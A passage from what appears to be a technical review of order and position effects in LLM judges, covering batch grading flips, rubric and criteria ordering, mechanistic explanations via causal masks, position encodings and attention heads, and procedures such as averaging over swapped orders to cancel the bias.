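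The order of the neighbours accounted for 62% to 80% of the flips, the largest share for all five models on both tasks. The slot accounted for 5% to 17% and membership for at most 14%. Balancing only the slots would therefore leave most of the flips uncorrected.

The estimate for membership is the least certain. The measure Xie and Alanwar chose in advance exaggerated the effect by giving the first slot too much weight. After they corrected it, the result was borderline. A later experiment, in which the judges graded every batch in nine orders, gave a more precise estimate that was above zero for every model on both tasks.

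### Texts and earlier verdicts

Xie and Alanwar tested separately how the texts of neighbouring items and the verdicts already written influence a judge. They stopped the judge just before it wrote its verdict on a chosen item, edited part of what it had read or written, and checked which verdict was now most likely. They did this for 200 items per task, placing each item once in the middle and once at the end of a batch.

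Replacing the earlier verdicts with those from another batch, while keeping the texts, changed 7% to 23% of decisions on harm and short answers. Replacing the neighbouring texts while keeping the verdicts changed 9% to 26%. The verdicts and the texts therefore affect decisions to a similar degree.

Both the presence and the content of earlier verdicts affected the judges' decisions. Lowering each earlier verdict by one level changed 8% to 54% of decisions. Shuffling the judge's own earlier verdicts, so that they no longer matched their items, changed 5% to 19%. Replacing them with the verdicts the judge had given the same items when grading them individually had the smallest effect, changing 2% to 12%.

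These percentages can't be added together. Replacing both the texts and the verdicts changed 9% to 22% of decisions, often less than replacing just one of them. Replacing only one leaves the judge with verdicts that don't fit the texts beside them. Xie and Alanwar found that this mismatch made the judges less certain, so it may account for part of the effect of each single replacement.

### Why small shifts change many decisions

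Xie and Alanwar explain the gap between stable accuracy and unstable decisions with a threshold model. Each item has an underlying score, the batch pushes that score up or down a little, and the decision is "yes" if the result is above a cut-off. Let *D* be the share of the total variance in scores that comes from the batch. If scores follow a normal distribution and the cut-off is at the median, so that half the decisions are "yes", two independent batches give different decisions on a share of items equal to

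arccos(1 − *D*) / π ≈ √(2*D*) / π.

When the batch contributes 1% of the variance, 4.5% of decisions flip, and when it contributes 10%, 14.4% flip. A tenfold increase in the batch's share of the variance only about triples the flips, so even a very small influence on scores visibly affects decisions.

The square root appears because a push can change the decision on an item only if it is larger than the distance between the item's score and the cut-off. The number of such items is proportional to the typical size of a push, measured by the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance. The loss of accuracy is proportional to the variance itself. If the batch accounted for 10% of the variance among items with the same human label, an AUROC of 0.80 would fall only to about 0.79.

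The model's assumptions are strong, particularly that batches affect every item's score to the same degree. Its predictions were still close for patterns that Xie and Alanwar had not used to fit it. For example, it predicted the share of items that would receive at least one dissenting decision over six batches with an average error of 0.4 percentage points. The observed share was between 24.5% and 49.9%, depending on the judge and task.

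A judge's confidence only partly predicts which grades will flip between batches. Grades flipped 14% to 38% of the time for items the judge was unsure about when it graded them alone, and 6% to 21% of the time for items it was sure about.

### Voting over shuffled batches

One remedy, called BatchPrompt, is to grade each batch in several random orders and take the majority verdict on each item. Xie and Alanwar tried it with the five smaller models on harm and short answers, and counted how often the majority verdicts from two different groupings disagreed.

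| Orders per batch | Share of the original flips that remained |
|---|---|
| 3 | 71% to 76% |
| 5 | 60% to 69% |
| 9 | 52% to 60% |

For Qwen3-4B on harm, using nine orders reduced the flip rate from 13.3% to 6.9% but took nine times the compute. Progress was slow for two reasons. Shuffling a batch doesn't change which items are in it, so the effect of membership remains however many orders the judge sees. Majority voting is also inefficient, because it treats a narrow "yes" the same as a clear one. Under the threshold model, nine votes would leave 42% to 45% of the flips even if membership had no effect. With unlimited shuffling, 4.5% to 8.9% of all items would still flip under the same model.

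Voting over batches with different members also removes the effect of membership, but the result can still differ from the verdict the judge gives an item by itself. A single random batch disagreed with that verdict on 10.9% to 19.8% of items, and the majority of 15 random batches disagreed on 8.4% to 17.8%. For Gemma-4-E4B and Granite on harm, about half of this disagreement came from the change in strictness. In the other cases, most of it was specific to individual items.

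Batched verdicts are not necessarily worse. In four of the ten combinations of model and task, when the majority verdict across 15 batches differed from the verdict on the item alone, the majority verdict matched the human label more than half the time. Grading items one at a time keeps a student's mark from depending on who else is in the batch, but the mark may still be wrong.

Smaller batches only partly solve the problem. In batches of five, 9% to 16% of decisions differed from those made on single items, compared with 12% to 23% in batches of 50. Xie and Alanwar recommend grading ambiguous items separately and using prompt caching to control the cost. With caching, a provider stores the instructions that all the prompts share and charges less for reusing them, often a tenth of the normal price. If the instructions are 5,000 tokens long, each item in a batch of 25 is billed for 200 of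 those tokens plus its own text. An item in a separate prompt is billed for all 5,000 without caching, or the equivalent of 500 with it. Attention masks can also prevent items in the same prompt from influencing one another.

### Screening, search and student reports

Other studies of batches mostly compare batched and separate grading, so their results don't separate the effect of order from the other effects of sharing a prompt. In *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews*, Hida, Ribeiro and Hida (2026) had models decide which studies to include in five systematic reviews. According to Xie and Alanwar, between 1% and 27% of the decisions changed when the models moved from one study per prompt to batches of 20. The effect varied with how common relevant studies were, and Hida and colleagues also found that overall metrics did not always reflect changes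 in individual decisions. A changed decision can mean that nobody reads a relevant study.

*Batched Self-Consistency Improves LLM Relevance Assessment and Ranking* (Korikov, Du and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence on how a passage's position in a batch affects its score. In the study, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3 and Amazon Nova Pro scored how relevant passages were to a query, from 0 to 3. When the passages were in the order a search engine had returned them, Sonnet and Nova Pro scored most of them far lower in a batch than one at a time, except at the very front of the batch. Both sets of scores were for the same passages, so the search engine putting its best results first can't explain this pattern. GPT-4o's batched scores stayed close to its separate ones, with slight rises at both ends of the batch.

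Long batches caused a different problem. In randomly shuffled batches of 90, the models could barely distinguish relevant passages from irrelevant ones towards the end. Their performance was much steadier in batches of 30.

Even so, batching improved the final results when the judges repeated the task. Korikov and colleagues averaged each passage's scores over up to 15 calls and measured how well the averages separated relevant passages from irrelevant ones, on a scale where 100% is perfect. The table shows GPT-4o's results on a set of legal searches.

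| Passages per query | How GPT-4o saw them | One call | Average of 15 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | One at a time | 32% | 41% |
| 30 | All 30 together, shuffled | 30% | 45% |
| 90 | One at a time | 20% | 29% |
| 90 | All 90 together, shuffled | 14% | 29% |
| 90 | Shuffled into batches of 30 | 20% | 36% |

Korikov and colleagues suggest that a larger prompt makes the judge's scores vary more from call to call, so averaging can improve them more. This is compatible with the results of Xie and Alanwar, who also found that batching sometimes raised accuracy. The two papers measure different things, and better average separation is only weak evidence that any one passage would get the same score in another batch. The benefit also depends on shuffling and repetition. With a single call, batching did no better than separate scoring on these searches, and it did worse with 90 passages in one prompt.

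Grading each student's work in a separate message can cause the same problem as grading in a batch if the earlier messages remain in view. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading*, tested this with Grok-4.1-Fast and 50 reading reports from a graduate software engineering course. The model graded the reports under three conditions: independently, with the history kept in alphabetical order of file name, and with the history kept in reverse order. They ran each condition three times and averaged the marks.

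Keeping the history shifted the marks significantly in both orders (*p* < 0.001). The marks from the two orders did not differ significantly from each other (*p* = 0.151), but order could still have affected individual students. The test detects a general shift up or down, and there may be none if reversing the order raised some students' marks and lowered others'.

The students' rankings suggest that this happened. Zhou and colleagues measured agreement between rankings with an intraclass correlation, which is 1 when two sets of marks place students identically relative to one another. The correlation between the two orders was 0.532, while repeated independent runs on all 180 reports from the course had agreed at 0.67 or better. Averaging over three runs should have increased agreement between the two orders, so randomness alone is unlikely to explain the lower figure, although the two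 figures come from different sets of reports.

Zhou and colleagues also report that independent grading was best at identifying weak work. It placed 41.7% of the reports with low human grades in its bottom fifth, compared with 33.3% and 25.0% for the two sequential orders. These percentages probably correspond to five, four and three reports out of 12, too few to support a conclusion.

### Lists of three and five responses

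In the list experiment by Shi and colleagues, four judges picked the best of three answers to MT-Bench questions. A judge counted as consistent only if it chose the same winner in each of three orders.

Giving the same verdict in three orders is a harder test than giving it in two. Ignoring ties, a judge that picked at random would be consistent on half of all pairs but only one in nine lists. A fairer comparison is how often, on average, the verdicts from two of the three orders agree. When the three verdicts are not all the same, at most one of the three possible pairs of verdicts matches. If a judge is consistent on a share *c* of lists, its average agreement between two orders is therefore between *c* and *c* + (1 − *c*)/3.

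| Judge | Consistent on pairs | Consistent on lists of three | Implied agreement between two orders of a list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 82% | 67% | 67% to 78% |
| GPT-4o | 76% | 68% | 68% to 79% |
| Gemini-1.5-pro | 62% | 55% | 55% to 70% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 70% | 34% | 34% to 56% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo was clearly less stable with three answers than with two. It also failed to return a usable verdict 12% of the time. Claude-3.5-Sonnet was slightly less stable, while the results for GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-pro are compatible with no change. The lists and the pairs contained different combinations of models, so the quality gaps between answers may have differed too.

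Shi and colleagues rotated the answers, testing the orders 1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2 but not the three reversed orders. Every answer appeared in each position, but answer 2 always came right after answer 1 unless it came first. This gap matters more for longer lists. If the sequence of neighbours matters as much in lists as it does in batches, this method will miss some order sensitivity.

GPT-5.2, a more recent judge, showed only a small slot preference when ranking five responses. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) had the model rank five models' answers to each of 3,000 questions five times, with the order shuffled every time. An unbiased judge would put the response in each slot first 20% of the time, and the actual rates ranged from 17.9% to 22.4%. With 15,000 rankings, that spread is too large to be chance, but it is far smaller than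 many of the pairwise effects.

The rankings differed across shuffles even though slot preference was low. The five rankings of each question had an average Kendall correlation of 0.776 (1 means the same order and −1 the reverse), so two rankings of five responses disagreed on roughly one of the ten possible pairs on average. Their agreement on the winner implies that two shuffled rankings put different responses first about one time in five. Sana and colleagues ran the judge at temperature zero but did not report repeats of the same order, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement came from shuffling.

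### Score descriptions in a rubric

Xu and colleagues tested whether judges favour certain positions in a rubric's list of scores. They used six open models with 9 to 120 billion parameters, four datasets, and rubrics that describe each score from 1 to 5. Reversing the list would leave the 3 in the middle, so they used ten orders: the five rotations of 1-2-3-4-5 and the five of 5-4-3-2-1. Each score appears twice in every position. Across the ten orders, a judge that paid attention only to the descriptions would choose each position 20% of the time, whatever the quality of the responses.

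The table shows how often the judges chose the first and last positions on the two datasets with human ratings, HANNA (short stories) and SummEval (news summaries).

| Judge | HANNA: first | HANNA: last | SummEval: first | SummEval: last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.4% | 18.9% | 27.8% | 16.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 19.2% | 20.6% | 20.3% | 21.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.6% | 21.2% | 20.9% | 23.7% |
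| Qwen3.5-27B | 17.4% | 24.3% | 18.4% | 22.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 21.3% | 24.9% | 21.6% | 24.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 13.9% | 29.3% | 11.5% | 31.4% |

GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first position and Gemma-3-27B favoured the last, while GPT-OSS-120B was almost neutral. The larger model was less biased in the GPT-OSS family but more biased in the Gemma family, so size does not explain the pattern. When a rubric lists scores from 1 to 5, these preferences would tend to make GPT-OSS-20B harsher and Gemma-3-27B more generous.

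Changing the settings or the wording did not remove the preference. It was about the same at every temperature tested, and more reasoning did not reliably reduce it in the GPT-OSS models. Telling the judges to ignore the order of the options had almost no effect, and describing the scores in prose instead of a list made the preference about 20% stronger. Adding two worked examples, one for each end of the scale, reduced it by about a third. Rubrics with three or five scores generally produced less bias than those with two or nine.

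Averaging a judge's scores over ten balanced orders cancels its preference for a position, but this did not always bring the scores closer to human ratings. Xu and colleagues compared this method with repeating the usual order ten times, and found that changing the order gave a detectably higher correlation with human ratings in eight of 12 combinations of judge and dataset. The largest gain in correlation was 0.083, for GPT-OSS-20B on SummEval, while Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B showed no gain on HANNA. Ten random orders worked about as well as the ten balanced ones. Using three orders gave 70% of the improvement, and using five gave 87%.

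It is less clear that removing position bias caused the improvement. At temperature zero, repeating the same prompt gives nearly the same whole-number score each time, so averaging the repeats adds almost nothing. Averaging over different orders produces fractional scores, which can separate responses that would otherwise tie. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of removing bias from the effect of finer scores.

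On datasets with four responses per prompt, averaging scores over ten rubric orders instead of using the usual one changed the top-ranked response on 15% to 41% of prompts. Even GPT-OSS-120B, which had almost no overall preference for a position, changed its top choice on 21% to 38% of prompts. Some of these changes may be ties that the finer averaged scores resolved. Comparing two single orders, with ties counted separately, would show how often rubric order alone changes the winner.

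The order of the criteria also matters. When a prompt asked for several scores at once, moving a criterion within the list changed its average score significantly in 58 of 60 tests. The largest difference between a criterion's highest and lowest average scores across positions was 0.80 points on the five-point scale, for Qwen3.5-9B on SummEval. The judges wrote their scores one after another, so earlier scores may have influenced later ones, as they do in batches, but Xu and colleagues did not test this. Averaging scores over different orders of the criteria detectably improved the correlation with human ratings in six of 12 cases, by at most 0.09.

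## What inside the model produces order effects

Two parts of the standard language-model design, the causal mask and position encodings, make a judge's computation depend on the order of the responses. Experiments on open models have also found internal components that account for part of the position bias. It is much less clear why a particular judge favours one slot, or why its preference is so much stronger than another judge's on the same texts.

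### How a decoder processes two responses

Most judges are decoders, which are transformers that generate text one token at a time. A decoder turns each token in the prompt into a list of numbers and updates these lists in a stack of layers, often several dozen. Part of each layer processes every token separately and in the same way. The other part, attention, moves information between tokens. For token *i*, the model computes a score *z*ᵢⱼ for each token *j* that it can draw on, and gives token *j* the weight

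*a*ᵢⱼ = exp(*z*ᵢⱼ) / Σ exp(*z*ᵢₖ), summed over all *k* ≤ *i*.

The sum stops at *i* because the causal mask prevents a token from using any later token. Decoders learn by predicting the next token, and without the mask they could read that token from the input.

In a pairwise prompt, the model's representation of the first response can depend on the instructions and the question, but not on the second response. Its representation of the second response can also depend on the first. Swapping the responses therefore changes how the model represents both.

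Position encodings add another asymmetry by making attention scores depend on the distance between tokens. The most widely used method, rotary encoding, rotates the vectors used to compute each score by an angle that depends on the token's position. A simpler method, ALiBi, subtracts a penalty that grows with distance. Both tend to strengthen attention to nearby tokens. The judge begins its answer from the last token of the prompt, which is closer to the second response than to the first.

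Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, point out that every operation in a transformer except the attention mask and the position encodings gives the same result wherever a token stands. They also prove that changing both so that the model treats all the responses alike makes its output identical in every order. These results show where order enters the computation, but not which slot benefits or by how much, since a model could in principle learn to compensate for the asymmetry.

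A judge that writes an explanation before its verdict has another source of order effects, because each word it writes becomes input for the next. If it discusses the first response first, those comments can influence what it writes about the second, much as earlier verdicts influence later ones in a batch.

### The pull towards early tokens

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, worked out what the causal mask does over many layers. A three-token prompt shows the mechanism. If every token divides its attention equally among itself and the tokens before it, the third token's content comes from each original token in the proportions shown in the table.

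| Layers | From token 1 | From token 2 | From token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | 79% | 18% | 4% |

After one layer the shares are equal. In the second layer, the third token draws on a version of the second token that is already half made up of the first, so the first token contributes both directly and through the second. Each further layer adds more indirect routes.

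The main theorem in the paper extends this to attention weights that depend on content. As the number of layers grows, the first token's share of every token's content approaches 100%. After *t* layers, the share that comes from any later token *j* is at most

*C*(1 − (*j* − 1)*ε*)^*t*,

where *C* and *ε* are constants between 0 and 1. The theorem assumes that the weights used to compute attention scores stay below a fixed size in every layer, and that the transformations applied to the content do not grow without limit when multiplied together. It covers networks that consist only of attention, with no position encodings. The result depends on the exponential formula for attention weights, which never gives a permitted token a weight of exactly zero.

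Position encodings pull the other way. If the penalty is *m* for each token of distance, a token *x* places back contributes an amount roughly proportional to

(*t* + *x* choose *x*) · *e*^(−*mx*).

This is largest at about *x* = *t* / (*e*^*m* − 1). With *m* = 0.1 and *t* = 24, the peak is about 228 tokens back, and doubling the depth doubles that distance. Greater depth therefore favours earlier text, and a stronger distance penalty favours more recent text.

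Wu and colleagues confirmed the pattern in small attention-only networks trained to find a matching item among eight. Deeper networks favoured earlier items more, even when the right item had been equally common in every position during training. Accuracy was lowest in the middle of the list only when the training data had favoured both the first and last positions and the network had position encodings.

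Large models still use tokens after the first, contrary to the attention-only theory. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the difference to residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output so that a token keeps some of its own content. With these included, influence no longer has to collapse onto the first token, and the prediction is often U-shaped, with the start and end of the prompt mattering most. The researchers compared predicted and measured influence in 30 combinations of model and dataset. The average distance between the two, where zero is a perfect match, was 0.62 for the attention-only theory and 0.09 for the theory with residual connections. When they strengthened or weakened attention relative to the residual connections in six models, influence shifted in the predicted direction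 in all 24 comparisons.

The U-shape can appear without training. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) found it in a 24-layer Qwen2 network with random weights, and removing the rotary position encoding left it almost unchanged. The trained network had the same overall shape, with added spikes.

The theory does not establish that primacy and recency in judges are the two arms of this U. It describes how much a token influences the model's output, and a response can have more influence without being favoured. A judge that gave extra weight to the first response, for example, might also give extra weight to its mistakes. The two responses are also usually not at the ends of the prompt, since instructions come before them and a final question often comes after. Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the link between influence and performance on actual tasks to future work.

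Judges also vary too much for a single architectural bias to explain their behaviour. On the same news summaries, Zhang and colleagues found almost no slot preference in DeepSeek-V4-Flash and an overwhelming preference for the second slot in Claude Haiku 4.5. Training presumably explains some of this difference, but none of these studies traced a judge's preference to its training data.

Distance might explain why judges tended to favour the summary next to the article in the experiment by Zarei and colleagues. If position encodings strengthen attention between neighbouring passages, more information may pass between the article and the summary beside it. This is a conjecture, because the researchers varied the prompt and did not examine the models' internals.

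### Predicting a flip before the verdict

Shaik and colleagues tested whether they could predict from a judge's internal state that its verdict would flip when the order is swapped. Their four small judges wrote brief reasoning, a confidence score from 0 to 100 and then a one-token verdict. Just before the verdict, the researchers recorded the judge's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that turns a weighted sum of the activations into a probability that the verdict will flip. They trained the probe on activations from the first order only, and used the swapped order only to label each pair as flipping or stable.

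The baseline was a classifier that used six features available without looking inside the model, including the judge's stated confidence, how strongly it leaned towards one verdict label, the difference in length between the responses, and which response the judge chose. The table gives the AUROC for telling flipping pairs from stable ones, where guessing gives 0.5.

| Judge | JudgeBench: probe | JudgeBench: six features | MT-Bench: probe |
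|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.640 | 0.578 | 0.685 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.762 | 0.668 | 0.735 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.850 | 0.776 | 0.853 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.621 | 0.508 | 0.734 |

The researchers applied probes trained only on JudgeBench to MT-Bench without adjusting them. The results held up, so the probes must have learned something that is not specific to one set of questions.

A judge's first choice can predict whether it will flip. For example, if a judge flips only towards the first slot, any pair on which it initially chose the second slot must be stable. Shaik and colleagues therefore also compared flipping and stable pairs on which the judge had made the same initial choice. The probe's lead over the six features was larger in this test, at 0.108 to 0.126.

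These results show that the activations contain information about flips, but not that the judge uses it, and Shaik and colleagues make no causal claim. Suppose a judge flips more often on reasoning questions than on coding questions. Its activations will certainly reflect the subject, so a probe could predict flips by detecting the subject, even if that part of the activations had no effect on the verdict. The probe might equally be detecting that two responses are hard to tell apart. The probe also uses activations from after the judge has written its reasoning, so it can't show whether the flip was already determined when the judge finished reading the prompt.

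### Switching off parts of the judge

To find causes, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the verdict changes. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) did this with 41 open judges in *Opening LLM Judges*. They distinguish three claims that are easy to confuse: that a probe can decode some information from the activations, that changing the activations changes the verdict, and that the judge used the decoded information to reach its verdict. Their evidence supports the first two.

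Each attention layer runs several separate attention computations, called heads, in parallel. Mukherjee and Sitaram ranked the heads by their effect on position bias and switched off the highest-ranked ones. This reduced the bias by 33% to 54%, while switching off randomly chosen heads reduced it by about 3%. Switching off heads selected on one benchmark also reduced the bias on others by 51%.

This is the most direct evidence so far about where position bias arises in a judge. Attention was always likely to be involved, because it is the only part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. The new finding is that a small set of heads carries a large share of the bias across different tasks. But roughly half of the bias remained, and the experiment does not show how these heads come to favour one slot. All 41 judges were open models small enough for the researchers to edit, so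 the result may not hold for the largest commercial models.

Length bias took a different form. One direction in the activations corresponded to response length, and removing it changed the measured length bias from 0.41 to −0.11. Agreement with human labels stayed the same, so removing a bias does not necessarily make a judge more accurate.

To find where the verdict forms, they also copied activations from a run with the answers swapped into a run with the original order, one depth at a time. The verdict typically began to change 58% of the way through the layers, but it could not be read directly from the activations until 91%. These depths are approximate because the test used only 10 depths and 8 to 12 pairs per judge. They also apply to decisions in general, not position bias in particular, because even a perfectly consistent judge gives the opposite letter when the answers are swapped.

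A common shortcut ranks components by their direct contribution to the output, without intervening on them. That ranking had a correlation of only 0.31 with the ranking from interventions. The shortcut misses effects that pass through later components, and 82% of the biased effect reached the output that way.

### Does the slot decide when quality does not?

Zarei and colleagues propose that a judge falls back on position when it must choose between two responses it can barely tell apart. Several findings fit this account, including that verdicts change more often when all the answers come from one model.

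Evidence from inside the judges partly supports the idea that they fall back on position when they can't tell which response is better. For each of 50 judges, Mukherjee and Sitaram trained a probe on the judge's internal activations to predict which response humans preferred, and compared it with the judge's own verdict averaged over both orders. On JudgeBench, the verdicts were right 54.5% of the time and the probes 54.8%. These judges apparently had little usable information about which response was correct, which is when a fallback would matter.

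The result was very different on LLMBar's misleading pairs, where the verdicts were right 45.6% of the time and the probes 84.6%. Length predicts the right answer on these pairs, so the probes could have been relying on it, but they still reached 68.6% after the researchers removed the influence of length and other surface features. With shuffled labels, the figure was 50.7%. A judge can therefore give poor verdicts even when its activations contain a useful quality signal, so "weak signal" has to refer to the signal's strength by the time it reaches the verdict.

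When swapping two responses flips a judge's verdict, the accuracy of its verdicts on those pairs doesn't show whether it detected the better response. The judges that Shaik and colleagues tested were right only about half the time on such pairs. A judge that couldn't tell which response was better would have about that accuracy, but so would one that detected the better response and always chose the first slot anyway, provided the correct response was first in half of the pairs.

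Similarity between the texts does not reliably predict order effects either. Zarei and colleagues found that flipped pairs were more similar than stable ones in only five of eight combinations of judge and layout. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), judges that could declare a tie did so every time they saw two identical plain texts, in both orders. Order affected their verdicts when only one text displayed citations. Judges can evidently recognise identical texts and declare a tie, so the fallback account applies best to forced choices and to texts whose differences are hard to weigh.

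The account also doesn't explain why the same judge prefers different slots in different layouts, or why some preferences are so strong. A preference as strong as Claude Haiku 4.5's on news summaries would override many real differences in quality, not just break ties.

In the slot-bonus model, by contrast, position always counts but changes the verdict only when the responses are close. Both accounts predict more flips on close pairs, so flip rates cannot distinguish them, but the judge's probabilities could. If *d* is the difference in quality between *x* and *y*, and *b* is the bonus for the first slot, the slot-bonus model gives log-odds that *x* wins of *d* + *b* when *x* comes first and *d* − *b* when it comes second. Swapping the order shifts them by 2*b*, however large *d* is. Under the fallback account, the shift should shrink towards zero as the difference in quality grows. Testing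 this would require a measure of quality that does not come from the judge, and none of these studies reports such a test.

### Encoders and people

Order effects can occur without a causal mask or generated text. In *Maya a1*, Khan and L (2026) tested Laya, a small model that answers multiple-choice questions without generating text. Laya is built on an encoder, a transformer in which every token can draw on every other token. Laya places a marker before each option and computes one score per marker.

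Laya answered 951 questions, each with its options in three to six different orders. It changed its answer at least once on 25.8% of them, or 19.7% of the English questions. This is a harder test than a single swap, so the figures are not comparable with judges' flip rates. Laya changed its answer more often when it was less confident, on 54% of questions in the least confident third compared with 8% in the most confident third.

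The layers that Laya adds on top of the encoder have no position information, so the effect has to enter through the encoder's position encodings. Laya's developers noted in their code that five identical options received clearly different scores. When Khan and L retrained the model with a layout that gives all the options the same positions and stops them from attending to one another, only 0.5% of answers changed. Position encodings can thus produce order sensitivity without a causal mask. However, Laya is still a transformer, and it chooses among options instead of judging responses.

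Order affects people's judgments too. In *Elements of Psychophysics* (1860), Gustav Fechner reported that people who compared two weights by lifting one after the other made systematic errors that depended on the order. Psychologists call this the time-order error.

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), two language models argued over which of two suspects in a detective story was guilty, and 369 people each judged one debate. These judges chose the real culprit 63% of the time when the side accusing that suspect spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second (*p* < 0.001).

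The side that spoke first won 63% of the time when it was right and 59% when it was wrong. The study can't establish that this apparently strong advantage came from speaking first, because it used only four stories and never changed the speaking order within a story. The correct side opened in two stories and spoke second in the other two. If the two stories in which it opened happened to be easier, accuracy would have differed in the same direction without any order effect. The *p*-value does not account for this because it treats the participants as independent. The speakers in a debate also answer each other, so the order can legitimately change what they say. Running each story in both speaking orders would control for differences in story difficulty, but it would not remove this effect on the arguments themselves.

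## Trials of judging procedures meant to cancel order effects

Developers can use most proposed corrections for order effects without retraining the judge. These corrections change the prompt, ask for more than one verdict, or set a rule for combining the answers. They differ in how much computation they need and in how they handle a pair whose verdict changes when the order is swapped.

### Instructions to ignore order

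Telling the judge in the prompt to disregard order requires no extra calls, but it did little to reduce order effects in the experiments by Wang and colleagues, Zheng and colleagues, and Xu and colleagues. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, put a similar instruction in prompts that asked GPT-4o to rank six or seven responses, and the model still tended to favour earlier responses.

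### Rules for combining two orders

Randomizing the order of each pair also requires no extra judgments. It stops one model from always getting the favored position, so a position preference cancels out on average over many pairs. Each verdict still depends on order as much as before. If swapping the order changes the verdict on 20% of 500 pairs, randomization alone gives the win rate a standard error of about one percentage point.

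The other rules need a second call with the responses swapped. Suppose that when *x* comes first, a judge gives probabilities of 0.70 for the first response, 0.20 for the second and 0.10 for a tie. When *y* comes first, it gives 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. The probability that *x* wins is therefore 0.70 in the first order and 0.30 in the second.

| Rule | *x* wins | *y* wins | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* first, one call | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
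| *y* first, one call | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Average of both orders | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Smaller of the two probabilities, rescaled | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| A win only if both orders agree, using the likeliest verdict in each | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Averaging has a useful property under the slot-bonus model. Let *d* be how much better the judge finds *x* than *y*, and *b* the bonus for the first slot. Leaving ties aside, the average favours *x* when

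1 / (1 + *e*^−(*d* + *b*)) + 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*d* − *b*)) > 1,

which is true exactly when *d* > 0. Averaging therefore picks the response that the judge would prefer without the bonus, however large the bonus is. This works only if the bonus is the same in both orders. A large bonus also pushes the two probabilities towards 1 and 0, so that the average ends up close to one half and small errors can tip it either way.

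The minimum rule comes from *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), an OpenAI study of whether ChatGPT treats users differently according to their names. The judge model had to choose which of two responses, if either, matched a harmful stereotype. It strongly favored one of the two response options over "no difference", even when the researchers swapped the responses. They therefore took the smaller of each outcome's probabilities under the two orders and rescaled the results to add up to one. In the example, the minima are 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, and dividing each by their sum of 0.60 gives the figures in the table.

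When a judge favours the first slot, each response gets its lower probability in the second slot, so the minimum rule compares both responses from the same disadvantaged position. The rule also makes a tie more probable when the two orders disagree. If the judge gave the first slot 0.90 in both orders and split the rest evenly between the second slot and a tie, averaging would leave the tie at 0.05, while the minimum rule would raise it to one third. Eloundou and colleagues report that other ways of combining the orders gave similar overall results, so their study is not evidence that the minimum rule beats averaging.

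Some procedures read the judge's probabilities from a single token, which can exaggerate verdict flips when the judge would otherwise begin with an explanation. The agree-or-tie rule needs only the written verdicts, so it avoids this problem, but it discards how strongly the judge preferred each response.

No rule for combining orders can correct a judge that prefers the worse response both times.

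### Writing the evidence first

Wang and colleagues tested averaging combined with a change to the prompt. The original template asked for two scores followed by an explanation, so the explanation could not influence the scores. They had the judge write its explanation first. In the full procedure, the judge produced three evaluations with the answers in each order, and the answer with the higher average score won. The table shows agreement with the researchers' majority labels on the 80 Vicuna–ChatGPT pairs.

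| Procedure | GPT-4 accuracy | GPT-4 cost | ChatGPT accuracy | ChatGPT cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores first | 52.7% | $2.00 | 44.4% | $0.10 |
| Evidence first, one sample | 56.5% | $2.00 | 52.6% | $0.10 |
| Evidence first, three samples in one order | 58.7% | $3.19 | 53.2% | $0.17 |
| Evidence first, six samples in one order | 60.9% | $6.38 | 55.6% | $0.34 |
| Evidence first, three samples in each order | 62.5% | $6.38 | 58.7% | $0.34 |
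| The same, with human labels for 20% of pairs | 73.8% | $23.10 | 71.3% | $18.30 |

Most of GPT-4's 9.8-point improvement came from writing the evidence first and taking more samples. At the same cost, using both orders beat six samples in one order by only 1.6 points, or about one pair out of 80. The difference for ChatGPT was 3.1 points, or two to three pairs. Both differences favor using both orders, but the experiment is too small to establish that a second order improves accuracy more than extra samples do.

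For the version with human help, Wang and colleagues used entropy to measure how mixed the six verdicts on each pair were. Entropy is zero when all six agree and highest when wins, losses and ties are equally common. People then labelled the 16 pairs with the most mixed verdicts.

Part of the gain is automatic because the labels came from the same three people whose majority vote defined the correct answer, so every selected pair the judge had got wrong was corrected. The published percentages imply that GPT-4 had been right on about 7 of those 16 pairs and on 43 of the other 64. Sending 16 random pairs to people would have raised accuracy to about 70%, so choosing the mixed pairs added roughly three more correct answers. With ChatGPT as the judge, selecting pairs by verdicts from both orders also worked better than using the same number of verdicts from one order.

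### Averaging before choosing a winner

Judging the answers in a second order helps more clearly when the judge's probabilities are available. Wang, Zhang and Choi compared two ways of combining the results from both orders, counting a tie as half a correct answer. The first took the judge's most likely verdict in each order and combined the two verdicts, which often gave a tie when they conflicted. The second averaged the probabilities across the two orders and then chose the most likely verdict.

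Wang, Zhang and Choi found a large difference for Llama-3.1-8B, which wrote a brief explanation and then called the first response better, worse or equal. With averaging first, its accuracy rose from 56.7% to 73.1% on RewardBench and from 57.5% to 78.1% on MT-Bench pairs where the human voters all agreed. GPT-4o gained less than half a point on each benchmark because its verdicts in the two orders conflicted much less often.

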